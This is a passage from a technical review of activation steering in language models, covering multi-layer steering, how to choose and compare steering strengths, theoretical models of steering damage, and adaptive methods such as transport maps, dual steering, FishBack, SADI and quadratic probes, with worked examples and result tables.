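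Panickssery and colleagues suspect that adding the vector at every token after the prompt limits how large it can be before the text deteriorates. They suggest that shifting fewer, well-chosen tokens might give a better balance between steering strength and text quality, but they didn't test this.

### One layer or several?

Shifts at several layers compound because the residual stream carries each one forward to the next. Suppose a researcher adds $\alpha v$ at $K$ consecutive layers, and that between additions each layer multiplies the shift it receives by $1 + c$. The total after the last addition is

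$$\alpha v\,\big[1 + (1+c) + (1+c)^2 + \dots + (1+c)^{K-1}\big]$$

If the layers don't respond to the shift, $c$ is zero and four additions produce four times the shift of a single addition. The total is about 5.4 times if each layer amplifies the shift by 20%, and about 1.9 times if each layer removes half of it. Real layers also turn part of the shift into other directions, which this formula doesn't include.

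Using a separate mean-difference vector for each layer can still shift the activations too far. The difference at layer 11 already contains most of the difference at layer 10, because the residual stream carries it forward. Adding both vectors at full strength can therefore move the activations at layer 11 about twice as far as intended. A researcher can reduce the strength at each layer, or compute the vectors in layer order with the earlier shifts already applied.

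Training the vectors for all layers together also means that no single vector has to produce the whole effect. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), vectors trained this way were nearly perpendicular to those trained to steer from a single layer. A vector that works well as part of a set may therefore work poorly on its own.

Adding the vector at several layers can help when the model undoes a shift made at only one. In *Stories in Space* (2026), adding a probe's weights at one layer, chosen for its accurate probes, didn't change the model's behaviour. Probes at later layers detected the shift at first, but it disappeared within a few layers, which the paper attributes to self-repair by the model. Steering at a range of layers produced an effect that lasted until the output. A shift at a single layer might have lasted longer with a mean-difference vector instead of the probe's weights.

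Steering at more layers has given mixed results. *First-Order Steering* (2026) derives vectors from changes to a model's weights and measures how well the steered text follows a requested style, such as using analogies or bullet points. Steering at all layers instead of one raised average adherence from 64.7% to 81.2% in Qwen and from 32.0% to 34.3% in Gemma, but lowered it from 42.5% to 35.4% in Mistral.

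In the joy experiment, steering at four layers had 3.6 times the effect of steering at layer 18 alone. But in both cases each shift was 12% as long as the activation it changed, so steering at four layers applied roughly four times as much steering in total. The larger effect could come from the added strength instead of the added layers. To separate the two, a researcher would have to tune the strength for each set of layers and compare the results at equal damage to ordinary text.

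## How strong should the shift be?

Xenos and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ up to 1, and Li and colleagues chose 15 for ITI. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, tried values up to 200. These numbers aren't comparable, because the length of the shift is $\alpha$ times the length of the vector, and the studies scaled their vectors differently.

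### Units of strength

Many studies multiply the raw mean difference by a coefficient $\alpha$, so an $\alpha$ of 1 adds the full difference. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that researchers usually report strength in these raw units, even though the same shift has less effect in larger models because their activation vectors are longer.

Another option is to scale the vector to length 1 and multiply it by a fraction $c$ of an activation's length $r$:

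$$h' = h + c\,r\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Xenos and colleagues take $r$ from the activation they are shifting, while *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses the average activation length over texts without the property. ITI uses standard deviations instead.

To convert between these units, suppose that a typical activation at some layer has length 280, the mean difference has length 40, and activations vary along its direction with a standard deviation of 10. A strength of 1 then has four possible meanings:

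| Unit | Length of the shift | In mean differences | As a share of activation length | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean difference | 40 | 1 | 14% | 4 |
| Activation length | 280 | 7 | 100% | 28 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 0.25 | 3.6% | 1 |
| Vector of length 1, with no other scaling | 1 | 0.025 | 0.4% | 0.1 |

The first two lengths are realistic. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) uses emotion vectors to steer a model that processes text and images. At three of the model's layers, activations had average lengths of about 244 to 391, and the mean differences had lengths of 33 to 59. The paper rejects activation length as its unit of strength because a strength of 1 would have produced a shift about seven times larger than any contrast in the data.

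Measuring strength relative to the length of a typical activation makes it easier to compare across layers and models, but doesn't show how far apart the two groups were. In the example, a strength of 0.14 is a shift of about 40 for every behaviour. That is twice the gap if the group averages for a behaviour are 20 apart, but two thirds of the gap if they are 60 apart. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports both the multiplier and the length of the shift relative to a typical activation, so readers can convert between them.

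### What researchers see as they raise the strength

Li and colleagues had no theoretical argument for a particular strength, so they varied both $\alpha$ and the number of heads $K$. They computed directions from 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, measured the results on another 5%, and averaged over five random seeds. As the strength increased, the true\*informative score rose and then fell, with replies of "I have no comment" becoming more common. They chose $K$ = 48 and $\alpha$ = 15.

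In a repeat search with more questions, the best $\alpha$ was 20 for the mean difference, 15 for the probe direction and 5 for contrast-consistent search. Even when $\alpha$ is measured in standard deviations, the same value can disturb the model by very different amounts in different directions. Random directions, for example, had a weak effect at an $\alpha$ of 20.

*A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) describes a similar trade-off, in which stronger steering brings out the concept more but raises perplexity, until the model produces gibberish. *What Can We Actually Steer?* tested coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that the expression of most traits peaked at low to moderate strength. Coherence and relevance fell as the coefficient increased, and approached zero at the highest strengths. A minority of traits, mostly related to style or formatting, benefited from stronger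 steering.

The $\alpha$ at which text breaks down varies by model and direction, and the breakdown can be sudden. *Model vs. User* (2026) steered models between pairs of competing values, such as self-direction and security. Qwen's text deteriorated at $\alpha$ = 2, Llama-8B's deteriorated sharply between 3 and 4, and Llama-70B's declined gradually up to 5. At $\alpha$ = 4, Llama-8B had a coherence score of 91.0 when steered towards one of these two values and 28.5 towards the other. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 in the worse direction reduced coherence to 11.6 but barely increased the steering effect, from −0.33 to −0.35.

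### A model simple enough to analyse

Taimeskhanov and colleagues ask what such curves should look like in theory. They divide the vocabulary into separate concepts of equal size, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. Every context (the text before the next token) contains tokens from only one concept. In the training data, each token has one fixed probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts.

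The analysis uses a simplified language model with no attention or MLPs. The model stores one freely adjustable vector $h$ for each context and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get the tokens' scores. The analysis assumes perfect training, so the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. The steering vector is the mean $h$ over contexts that belong to the target concept minus the mean $h$ over an equal number that don't.

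The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since real texts mix concepts and an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed set of words. The advantage is that the effect of steering has an exact formula, which follows in three steps:

1. The scores are linear in $h$. Adding $\alpha v$ therefore adds $\alpha$ times the difference between the two groups' average scores.
2. Because training is perfect, each score is the logarithm of the token's probability in the data, plus a constant that is the same for every token.
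3. Turning scores into probabilities cancels these constants.

Let $M(z)$ be the average log-probability of token $z$ after contexts with the concept, minus its average after those without it. If $p(z)$ is the token's original probability after a given context, its steered probability is

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Steering multiplies the probability of each token $z$ by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$ and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. $M(z)$ is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

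### Most tokens rise and then fall

Suppose a model is choosing between three words while a researcher steers it towards joy:

| Word | $M$ | $\alpha$ = 0 | $\alpha$ = 2 | $\alpha$ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joyful | 2 | 1.0% | 25.9% | 83.7% |
| happy | 1 | 9.0% | 31.5% | 13.8% |
| table | 0 | 90.0% | 42.6% | 2.5% |

"Happy" belongs to the target concept, but its probability first rises and then falls, because "joyful" has a higher $M$ and eventually displaces it. The derivative of the formula shows when this happens:

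$$\frac{d\,p_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z)\,\big[M(z) - \bar M(\alpha)\big]$$

Here $\bar M(\alpha)$ is the average of $M$ weighted by the steered probabilities. A token gains probability while its $M$ is above this average. The average rises with $\alpha$, because steering moves probability to tokens with a high $M$. At an $\alpha$ of about 2.25 it passes the $M$ of "happy", which then starts to lose probability. Only tokens with the highest $M$ keep gaining probability as $\alpha$ grows, and those with the lowest $M$ lose it throughout.

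Tokens outside the target concept always reach their peak probability at a lower strength $\alpha$ than tokens inside it. This suggests a useful middle range, where unrelated tokens are already becoming less likely but the model still has several suitable ones to choose from. Each peak's position depends on the prompt, which is a reason to vary $\alpha$ with the input.

### The target concept follows an S-curve

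The total probability of all tokens in the target concept follows a simpler pattern. In the example, "joyful" and "happy" together have a probability of 10% at $\alpha$ = 0, 57% at 2 and 97.5% at 4. This total keeps rising even while "happy" becomes less likely.

If $P$ is the total probability of a concept, its log-odds change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \bar M_{\text{in}} - \bar M_{\text{out}}$$

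where the two terms are the averages of $M$ over tokens inside and outside the concept, weighted by their steered probabilities. For the target concept, the first average is positive and the second is zero or negative, so $P$ always increases. It follows an S-curve because a given change in log-odds changes a probability most near 50% and hardly at all near 0 or 100%.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a special case in which the model represents concepts as directions nearly at right angles. Each unit of strength then adds the same amount to the log-odds, which gives an exact logistic curve. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' model, the rate can vary with $\alpha$.

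For the other concepts, Taimeskhanov and colleagues give a formula that conflicts with their description of it. They write that a concept containing none of the tokens with the highest or lowest $M$ returns to its unsteered probability as $\alpha$ grows. But their formula for the change in its average token probability tends to

$$-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{z\in C} p(z)$$

where $C$ is the set of tokens in the concept. This is minus the original average, so the steered probability goes to zero. Their proof agrees with the formula, as does the reasoning above, since the tokens with the highest $M$ end up with all the probability. Strong steering in this model therefore removes most other concepts from the output, whereas Park and colleagues' theory predicts that it leaves them unchanged. The difference comes from the assumptions. Park and colleagues steer along the true direction of a concept, which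 they assume to be separate from the others, while a mean difference can also contain parts of other concepts.

### Why the damage grows with the square of the strength

Let $L(\alpha)$ be the model's cross-entropy on its training data when steered with strength $\alpha$. Near zero, any smooth function is approximately

$$L(\alpha) \approx L(0) + L'(0)\,\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}L''(0)\,\alpha^2$$

A perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy, so $\alpha$ = 0 is a minimum. The slope at a minimum is zero, which removes the middle term and leaves

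$$L(\alpha) - L(0) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}L''(0)\,\alpha^2$$

Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that $L''(0)$ is the variance of $M$ over the tokens the model might write next, averaged over contexts. The damage therefore grows faster when the vector favours some likely tokens much more than others.

Unlike the damage, the benefit of steering is roughly proportional to $\alpha$ when the shift is small. In the three-word example, doubling $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the target concept's gain, from 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, but quadruples the increase in cross-entropy, from 0.0006 to 0.0025. A small shift therefore does little damage relative to its benefit, and each further increase does more.

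Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily makes a model worse overall, which is true of a perfectly trained model's average error on text like its training data. A steered model may still improve on a particular task. For example, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's cross-entropy on web text, but also its MMLU score.

### At very large strengths, the prompt no longer matters

Another result covers real transformers, which normalise the residual stream, dividing it by its length, before each layer reads it and again before the final prediction. Because of this, what later layers add stays within fixed bounds however large $\alpha$ becomes. The steering vector eventually outweighs both these additions and the original activation, so after normalisation only its direction remains. The scores approach

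$$W\,\mathrm{norm}(v)$$

which doesn't contain the prompt.

If an activation is seven times as long as the mean difference and at right angles to it, and we ignore later layers, an $\alpha$ of 1 turns the activation about 8 degrees towards the mean difference. An $\alpha$ of 7 turns it 45 degrees, and an $\alpha$ of 200 turns it 88 degrees. Cross-entropy therefore can't keep growing with the square of $\alpha$. It levels off once the model gives the same predictions for every text.

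### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on models from five families, ranging from 120 million to 8 billion parameters, and on a one-layer model with 9 million. They steered 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. They used Gemma 3 12B to write 500 texts expressing each concept. The comparison group was either 500 texts expressing the opposite or 500 that the model under test wrote from an empty prompt.

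The researchers took the eight most likely tokens at $\alpha$ = 200 and traced their probabilities at lower strengths. As the strength increased, most of the probabilities rose and then fell, and a few kept rising. Many of the tokens were related to the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy or "cardiovascular" and "clinical" for medicine. Fewer were related to it when the researchers steered early layers.

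Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text also behaved as predicted in every model, with a U shape around zero and a plateau at large strengths. The quadratic law doesn't specify where the U shape ends and the plateau begins, so a researcher can't extrapolate from a small $\alpha$ to a large one.

The S-curve prediction had weaker support. At each strength, the researchers sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present. They describe the prediction as partly confirmed and say it held more often than it failed. Curves were erratic for early layers, less consistent in Llama 2, and less clean for lying than for joy. In some cases punctuation became the most likely next token, so the text degenerated and the concept disappeared.

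Some failures came from the judge. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the measured presence of evil rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. Giving the judge a stricter prompt, with examples of what not to count, removed most of that early rise.

Under its original instructions, the judge also accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence. This helps explain why the S-curve is consistent with the inverted U. A text that repeats "joyful" a hundred times counts as a full success on this measure, but would get a lower score on Li and colleagues' measure because it is uninformative.

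### A different explanation of the damage

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the probabilities of two prepared answers to each question, one with the concept and one with its opposite, instead of judging generated text. The log-odds between the two answers measure preference, and their total probability measures utility, the model's ability to produce a valid answer of either kind.

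In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, preference rose almost linearly at small strengths and then flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. The linear rise agrees with *Belief Dynamics*, but the flattening does not fit its constant growth in the log-odds.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a model's activations normally stay close to a limited region of activation space, and that later layers process activations less reliably the further a shift moves them from that region. They model this with a factor that shrinks with distance from the region and weakens both preference and utility. With this factor, their curves for mean-difference vectors explained 95 to 99% of the variation, but the preference curve has nine adjustable parameters, so the close fit is only weak evidence for the explanation. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, steering does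 damage by concentrating probability on too few tokens, without any such region. Both causes may operate in a real model.

### Choosing a fixed strength

Neither theory gives a value for $\alpha$, so researchers still have to search for one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose first finding the strength at which the output degenerates, either because a few tokens take nearly all the probability or because the model responds the same way to every prompt. The second step is to search below that strength for the value that brings out the concept most while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

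Other studies use a similar rule with different measures of quality. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) first tests whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers. It picks the layer and strength with the highest trait score among those with an average coherence of at least 75, then tests strengths up to 0.5 above and below that strength in steps of 0.1. The first search uses only five questions per setting, so small differences between neighbouring strengths may be noise.

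*Steer Like the LLM* instead fixes a target for coherence and searches for the strength that meets it. It tries the middle of the range from 0 to 10, then keeps the upper half if the text is more coherent than the target and the lower half if it isn't. Ten steps narrow the range to about 0.01. The search works only if coherence falls steadily as strength increases, but it lets researchers compare methods at equal coherence. *Model vs. User* takes a more cautious approach and uses the smallest $\alpha$ with a statistically significant effect.

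Raj tested how well a quality budget holds up on new questions. He steered seven behaviours in both directions in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which gives 56 combinations. After choosing a layer for each behaviour, he tried strengths up to 2 and measured accuracy on MMLU and two tests of science and common sense. He then picked the strength with the largest effect on behaviour for which the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the budget on all three tests. Finally, he checked each chosen strength on questions he had not used before:

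| Maximum loss of accuracy | Combinations with a usable strength | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (77%) |

A combination passed if it had a clear effect on behaviour and stayed within the budget again. The average effect on behaviour was almost the same on both sets of questions, at 12.5 percentage points on the first and 12.4 on the second. With the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 vectors still changed behaviour, but only 9 kept accuracy within the limit.

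Raj acknowledges that part of this failure is statistical. Each accuracy test had about 1,200 to 1,500 questions. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with equal gains and losses. Average accuracy stays the same, but the 95% interval extends about 1.1 points either way, so this harmless shift would fail a 1-point budget unless the test had more questions.

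Setting a budget for the loss on one measure also doesn't prevent losses on others. At the strengths chosen under the 3-point budget, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose 6.6% on average, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell 10.2 points. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity tended to rise more when the shift was longer relative to a typical activation (rank correlation 0.82).

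Raj selected these strengths on multiple-choice questions, and they didn't always work for written answers. A judge rated each written answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour. Sycophancy averaged 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added. Hallucination averaged 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 whether the vector was added or subtracted, so subtracting it made the model hallucinate slightly more instead of less. A researcher who wants to change written answers should therefore choose the strength by testing written answers.

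## What methods adapt or replace the fixed shift?

The basic method adds the same vector $\alpha v$ to every activation, whether or not the text already has the property. Im and Li found that this can make a behaviour less likely when the model already tends towards it. The shift also doesn't depend on how widely the activations in each group vary.

Some methods modify the formula $h' = h + \alpha v$ by stretching or compressing the activations as well as shifting them. Others compute a different direction $v$ or let the strength $\alpha$ depend on the activation $h$.

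### Matching the spread as well as the mean

Suppose an activation is a single number that is normally distributed in each group of texts. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 2 in texts without the property, while its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 1 in texts with it. Adding the mean difference, 4, to activations from the first group gives them the right mean but leaves their standard deviation at 2. About 32% of the shifted activations then lie more than two units from the new mean, compared with 5% of activations from texts with the property. Later layers would therefore receive more values that are rare in ordinary text with the property.

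Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost, gives a map that avoids this. With one number, the map preserves order, so the lowest tenth of the first group goes to the lowest tenth of the second, and so on. For normal distributions with means $m_-$ and $m_+$ and standard deviations $s_-$ and $s_+$, it is

$$T(a) = m_+ + \frac{s_+}{s_-}\,(a - m_-)$$

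In the example, $T(a) = 4 + a/2$:

| Original activation | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a constant shift | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| After transport | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

If the standard deviations are equal, the map reduces to adding the mean difference. Transport still shifts the activations of texts that already have the property, moving an activation of 4 to 6. If the standard deviations were swapped, the map would be $4 + 2a$ and would send 4 to 12, further than the constant shift does.

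Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, fit a separate map of this kind to each coordinate of the activations. They sort the values from each group, match lowest with lowest, and fit a straight line $T(a) = \omega a + \beta$ to the matched values by least squares. The slope is

$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i (a_{(i)} - m_-)(b_{(i)} - m_+)}{\sum_i (a_{(i)} - m_-)^2}$$

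where $a_{(i)}$ and $b_{(i)}$ are the sorted values without and with the property. For example, the values −2, 0 and 2 matched with 3, 4 and 5 give a slope of 4/8, or 0.5. The researchers fit the maps in layer order, with the earlier maps already applied. When they want to remove a property, they also leave a coordinate unchanged if its value lies outside the range they observed in texts with that property, because the fit is least reliable there.

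The strength $\lambda$ blends the original activation with the transported one:

$$a' = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,T(a)$$

The researchers compared this method, Linear-AcT, with Mean-AcT, which uses the same procedure but fixes the slope at 1. Mean-AcT is therefore a mean-difference shift, and its $\lambda$ is the same as the usual $\alpha$. The toxicity test used 1,000 prompts from a collection that tends to draw out toxic text, and the truthfulness test used the version of TruthfulQA with one correct answer per question:

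| Model and measure | No shift | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxic continuations | 4.17% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
| Llama-3-8B, toxic continuations | 5.80% | 1.38% | 1.35% |
| Gemma-2-2B, TruthfulQA | 21.1% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, TruthfulQA | 25.5% | 32.9% | 33.2% |

Linear-AcT and Mean-AcT tie on toxicity. On TruthfulQA, Linear-AcT leads by 0.9 points in Gemma, which is more than the variation between runs, and by 0.3 points in Llama, which is not. Linear-AcT, which also matches the spread of the activations, did slightly more damage in Gemma's toxicity test. It raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 14.0 to 14.8, while Mean-AcT raised it to 14.2.

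Linear-AcT and Mean-AcT differed more clearly when the researchers made Gemma-2-2B write about seven concepts, such as football and clouds. The concepts appeared most often at a $\lambda$ of about 1 with Linear-AcT, as the theory predicts, and at about 2.5 with Mean-AcT. A map that works best at full transport ($\lambda = 1$) could remove the need to search for the right strength. But Mean-AcT also did best at 1 in the toxicity and truthfulness tests, so the evidence for this advantage comes from one task in one language model.

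Treating each coordinate separately ignores correlations between them. Representation Surgery, a method that Singh and colleagues published in 2024, includes a map that matches the whole covariance matrix:

$$T(h) = \mu_+ + A\,(h - \mu_-), \qquad A = \Sigma_-^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_-^{1/2}\,\Sigma_+\,\Sigma_-^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\,\Sigma_-^{-1/2}$$

Here $\mu_-$ and $\mu_+$ are the group means, and $\Sigma_-$ and $\Sigma_+$ are the covariance matrices. With one coordinate, $A$ becomes $s_+/s_-$, as above. Among all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that match both the mean and the covariance, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance. It needs far more data than a mean difference because an activation with 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances. If a researcher has fewer texts than coordinates, the estimated covariance matrix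 has no inverse and needs regularisation.

### Directions that disturb the output less

Matching distributions makes steered activations look more like natural ones. Another aim is to change the concept while altering the model's other predictions as little as possible. Suppose a model continues "He is my" with "father" 60% of the time, "mother" 10% and "friend" 30%, and a researcher wants "father" and "mother" to be equally likely. Shifting the probabilities to 35%, 35% and 30% would achieve this and leave "friend" unchanged. Shifting them to 25%, 25% and 50% would also make "father" and "mother" equally likely, but would raise "friend" by 20 percentage points.

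Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, propose dual steering to prevent such leaks. It works on the final vector $\lambda$, from which the model computes its token probabilities. Each $\lambda$ corresponds to an average output vector, weighted by those probabilities:

$$\phi(\lambda) = \sum_y P(y \mid \lambda)\,\gamma(y)$$

Ordinary steering adds a multiple of a probe's weights $\beta$ to $\lambda$. Dual steering adds it to $\phi$ instead, and then finds the $\lambda'$ that produces the new average:

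$$\phi(\lambda') = \phi(\lambda) + t\,\beta$$

The paper proves that if the probe measures the concept correctly, dual steering reaches a given probe score with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original predictions. It also changes the other predictions as little as possible if the concept varies independently of everything else in the output. In the example, independence means that the balance between "father" and "mother" doesn't depend on how likely the model is to name a parent.

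No simple formula gives $\lambda'$, so the researchers approach it in small steps. At each step they solve

$$\big(\mathrm{Cov}[\gamma \mid \lambda] + aI\big)\,u = \beta$$

for $u$, move $\lambda$ a short distance in that direction, and compute the covariance again. This is the covariance of the output vectors under the current prediction, so it changes with the prompt. The small constant $a$ keeps the equation solvable when a few tokens have almost all the probability.

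Dual steering preserved unrelated predictions better than ordinary steering across the concepts tested, both in Gemma-3-4B and in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with text. The concepts for Gemma included verb tense and English versus French. In one example, the goal was to change a verb to its third-person form after the words "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Ordinary steering temporarily moved much of the probability to "to", while dual steering moved it from "maintain" to "maintains".

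The advantage over adding the plain mean difference was smaller. When Park and colleagues added the mean difference of the final vectors, KL divergence also stayed low for several concepts, although the ranking of unrelated tokens could still change. Their argument against ordinary steering applies most directly to adding a probe's weights.

Dual steering applies only at the last step, whereas researchers usually steer middle layers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend the idea to those layers. Let $J$ be the matrix describing how a small change at the chosen layer affects the final vector, and let $H$ be the covariance of the output vectors. For a small shift $\delta h$, the KL divergence between the original and steered predictions is approximately

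$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta h^\top G\,\delta h, \qquad G = J^\top H J$$

With $q = J^\top\beta$ for the direction that raises the concept's score fastest, the shift that raises it by $\rho$ at the lowest cost is

$$\delta h = \frac{\rho}{q^\top G^{-1} q}\;G^{-1}q$$

If $G$ has no inverse, a generalised inverse takes its place.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates that raise the concept's score equally, so $q$ = (1, 1). Changing the first disturbs the output nine times as much as changing the second, so $G$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A step along $q$ that raises the score by 1 is (0.5, 0.5), which disturbs the output by 1.25. The formula gives (0.1, 0.9), which raises the score by the same amount but disturbs the output by 0.45, because it mostly changes the second coordinate.

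The researchers tested three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". For each prompt, they adjusted the strength of every method until it reached the same probability of the new form, then measured the KL divergence over all tokens not involved in the concept. The table gives the median of each method's divergence divided by FishBack's, so values above 1 favour FishBack:

| Method compared with FishBack | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
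|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| FishBack without the correction by $G$ | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

FishBack caused less disturbance than contrastive activation addition (CAA), which uses the plain mean difference, in about 70% of cases in each model. The results for the two larger models come from early and middle layers. At about three quarters of the depth, correcting by $G$ no longer gave a significant gain.

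Representation Surgery had a higher median than CAA in all three models, so these results give no sign that matching the covariance reduces side effects. This evidence is weak because the medians cover partly different prompts. The researchers also varied the strength of every rival method along a fixed direction, which may omit part of an affine map's effect.

The measure also misses one kind of disturbance. It rescales the probabilities of the unrelated tokens to add up to 1 before comparing them, so it doesn't detect probability moving from the concept's tokens to the unrelated ones if the unrelated tokens' relative probabilities stay the same. In the example with the parents, "friend" is the only unrelated token, so its rise from 30% to 50% would count as no disturbance. Park, Nief and colleagues include such changes in their measure.

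FishBack outperformed the mean difference in three models, but the evidence comes from one paper and covers only verb forms, judged by the next token. A property such as sycophancy has no list of word pairs from which to build the probe, and it can be judged only over a whole answer. FishBack also needed a few hundred partial forward passes for each steered prediction in the 8-billion-parameter models, whereas adding a stored vector takes almost no time.

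### Letting the input set the strength

A simpler way to adapt steering is to keep the direction fixed and vary the strength, using a gate:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,g(h)\,v$$

The gate $g(h)$ could be one minus a linear probe's estimate of the probability that the property is present. If the probe returns 0.1, the activation receives 90% of the full shift, and if it returns 0.95, the activation receives 5%. *Steering When Necessary*, a successor to inference-time intervention (ITI), applies this idea. The gate is meant to reduce the shift for texts that already have the property, but it depends on the probe, which may misjudge unfamiliar texts. The probe's score can also rise without a matching change in what the model writes.

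Wang, Yang and Peng (2025), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, use the mean difference only to decide which parts of the activations to change. Their method, SADI, has three steps:

1. Compute the mean difference between correct and incorrect answers in every layer.
2. Make a mask $M$ with a 1 for each of the $K$ elements with the largest differences and a 0 for all the others.
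3. While the model processes a new prompt, multiply the selected elements by $1 + \delta$.

As a formula, with $\odot$ for multiplication element by element, this is

$$h' = h + \delta\,(h \odot M)$$

If $h$ = (2, −3, 1), the mask selects the first two elements, and $\delta$ is 0.5, then the result is (3, −4.5, 1). The shift therefore depends on the prompt, but the sign of each element's shift depends only on the sign of that element. Suppose the second element tends to be −1 in correct answers and −3 in incorrect ones. SADI would move it from −3 to −4.5, further from −1, whereas adding the mean difference would move it toward −1.

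The researchers tried the method on residual-stream elements, on neurons inside the MLPs and on the outputs of attention heads. For Llama 2 7B Chat, average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tasks was as follows:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 64.9% |
| ITI | 67.7% |
| CAA | 68.4% |
| SADI on the residual stream | 66.1% |
| SADI on neurons | 67.2% |
| SADI on attention heads | 70.1% |

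Only the version for attention heads beat the plain mean difference. It did better on six of the seven tasks, but StoryCloze (story completion) and COPA (cause and effect) account for about three quarters of its lead. The version for the residual stream lowered accuracy on StoryCloze from 65% to 56%. Because CAA shifts the residual stream, comparing it with the attention-head version changes both where and how the model is modified, and the location may explain as much of the better result as the method does.

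SADI's advantage was larger on written answers to TruthfulQA. The attention-head version raised the true\*informative score from 66.5% to 76.6%, while CAA lowered it to 60.0% by making answers less informative. The residual-stream version doubled the score for choosing the one correct answer, from 33% to 67%, but cut the true\*informative score to 25%. Selecting a version by multiple-choice score alone would therefore have favoured the one that wrote the worst answers. The paper also reports that SADI generalises to three other models with about 7 billion parameters.

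### Quadratic probes

A gate adjusts only the length of the shift. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, derive a shift whose length and direction both depend on the activation. They train a probe with a quadratic term

$$f(h) = h^\top W h + w^\top h + b$$

and steer in the direction that raises its score fastest:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(2Wh + w)$$

With $W$ at zero, this is ordinary steering with a linear probe's weights. The meaning of the extra term is easiest to see when both groups follow normal distributions. The best quadratic probe then gives the shift

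$$\Sigma_+^{-1}(\mu_+ - h) - \Sigma_-^{-1}(\mu_- - h)$$

The first part moves the activation towards the mean of the texts with the property, and the second moves it away from the mean of the texts without it. Each part gives more weight to directions in which its group varies little. If the two groups have the same covariance, the terms containing $h$ cancel, and every activation is shifted in the same direction, the one given by linear discriminant analysis. If the groups also vary equally in every direction, this is the direction of the mean difference.

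In the one-number example, the shift is $4 - 0.75a$ at a strength of 1. It moves an activation of 0 by 4 but an activation of 4 by only 1, so texts that already have the property change less than with a constant shift or transport. If the standard deviations were swapped, to 2 for texts with the property and 1 for the others, the shift would instead be $1 + 0.75a$. An activation of 0 would then move by 1 and an activation of 4 by 4, so the texts that least needed steering would change the most.

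Because the shift is affine in $h$, a researcher can store it in the weights of the linear layer that produces the activation:

$$W_{\text{new}} = (I + 2\alpha W)\,W_{\text{layer}}$$

with a matching change to the bias. The steered model then needs no extra computation. Zhu and Khalili prove that quadratic probes are the most complex smooth probes for which this works. The residual stream is an exception even for them, because a layer passes it on by addition, and no weight matrix exists to hold the change.

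They compared the method with a constant mean difference on TruthfulQA, using GPT-4o as the judge and the strength that gave each method its best multiple-choice score:

| Model and method | True\*informative | One correct answer | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, mean difference | 18.8% | 33.8% | 2.17 |
| Llama-2-7B, quadratic | 20.4% | 35.4% | 2.41 |
| Gemma-3-12B, mean difference | 16.4% | 50.7% | 3.03 |
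| Gemma-3-12B, quadratic | 20.7% | 51.4% | 2.97 |

The gains in written answers are larger than the variation between runs, but the multiple-choice gains are not. In Llama, the gain came with more damage to ordinary text, so it might have been smaller at equal cross-entropy.

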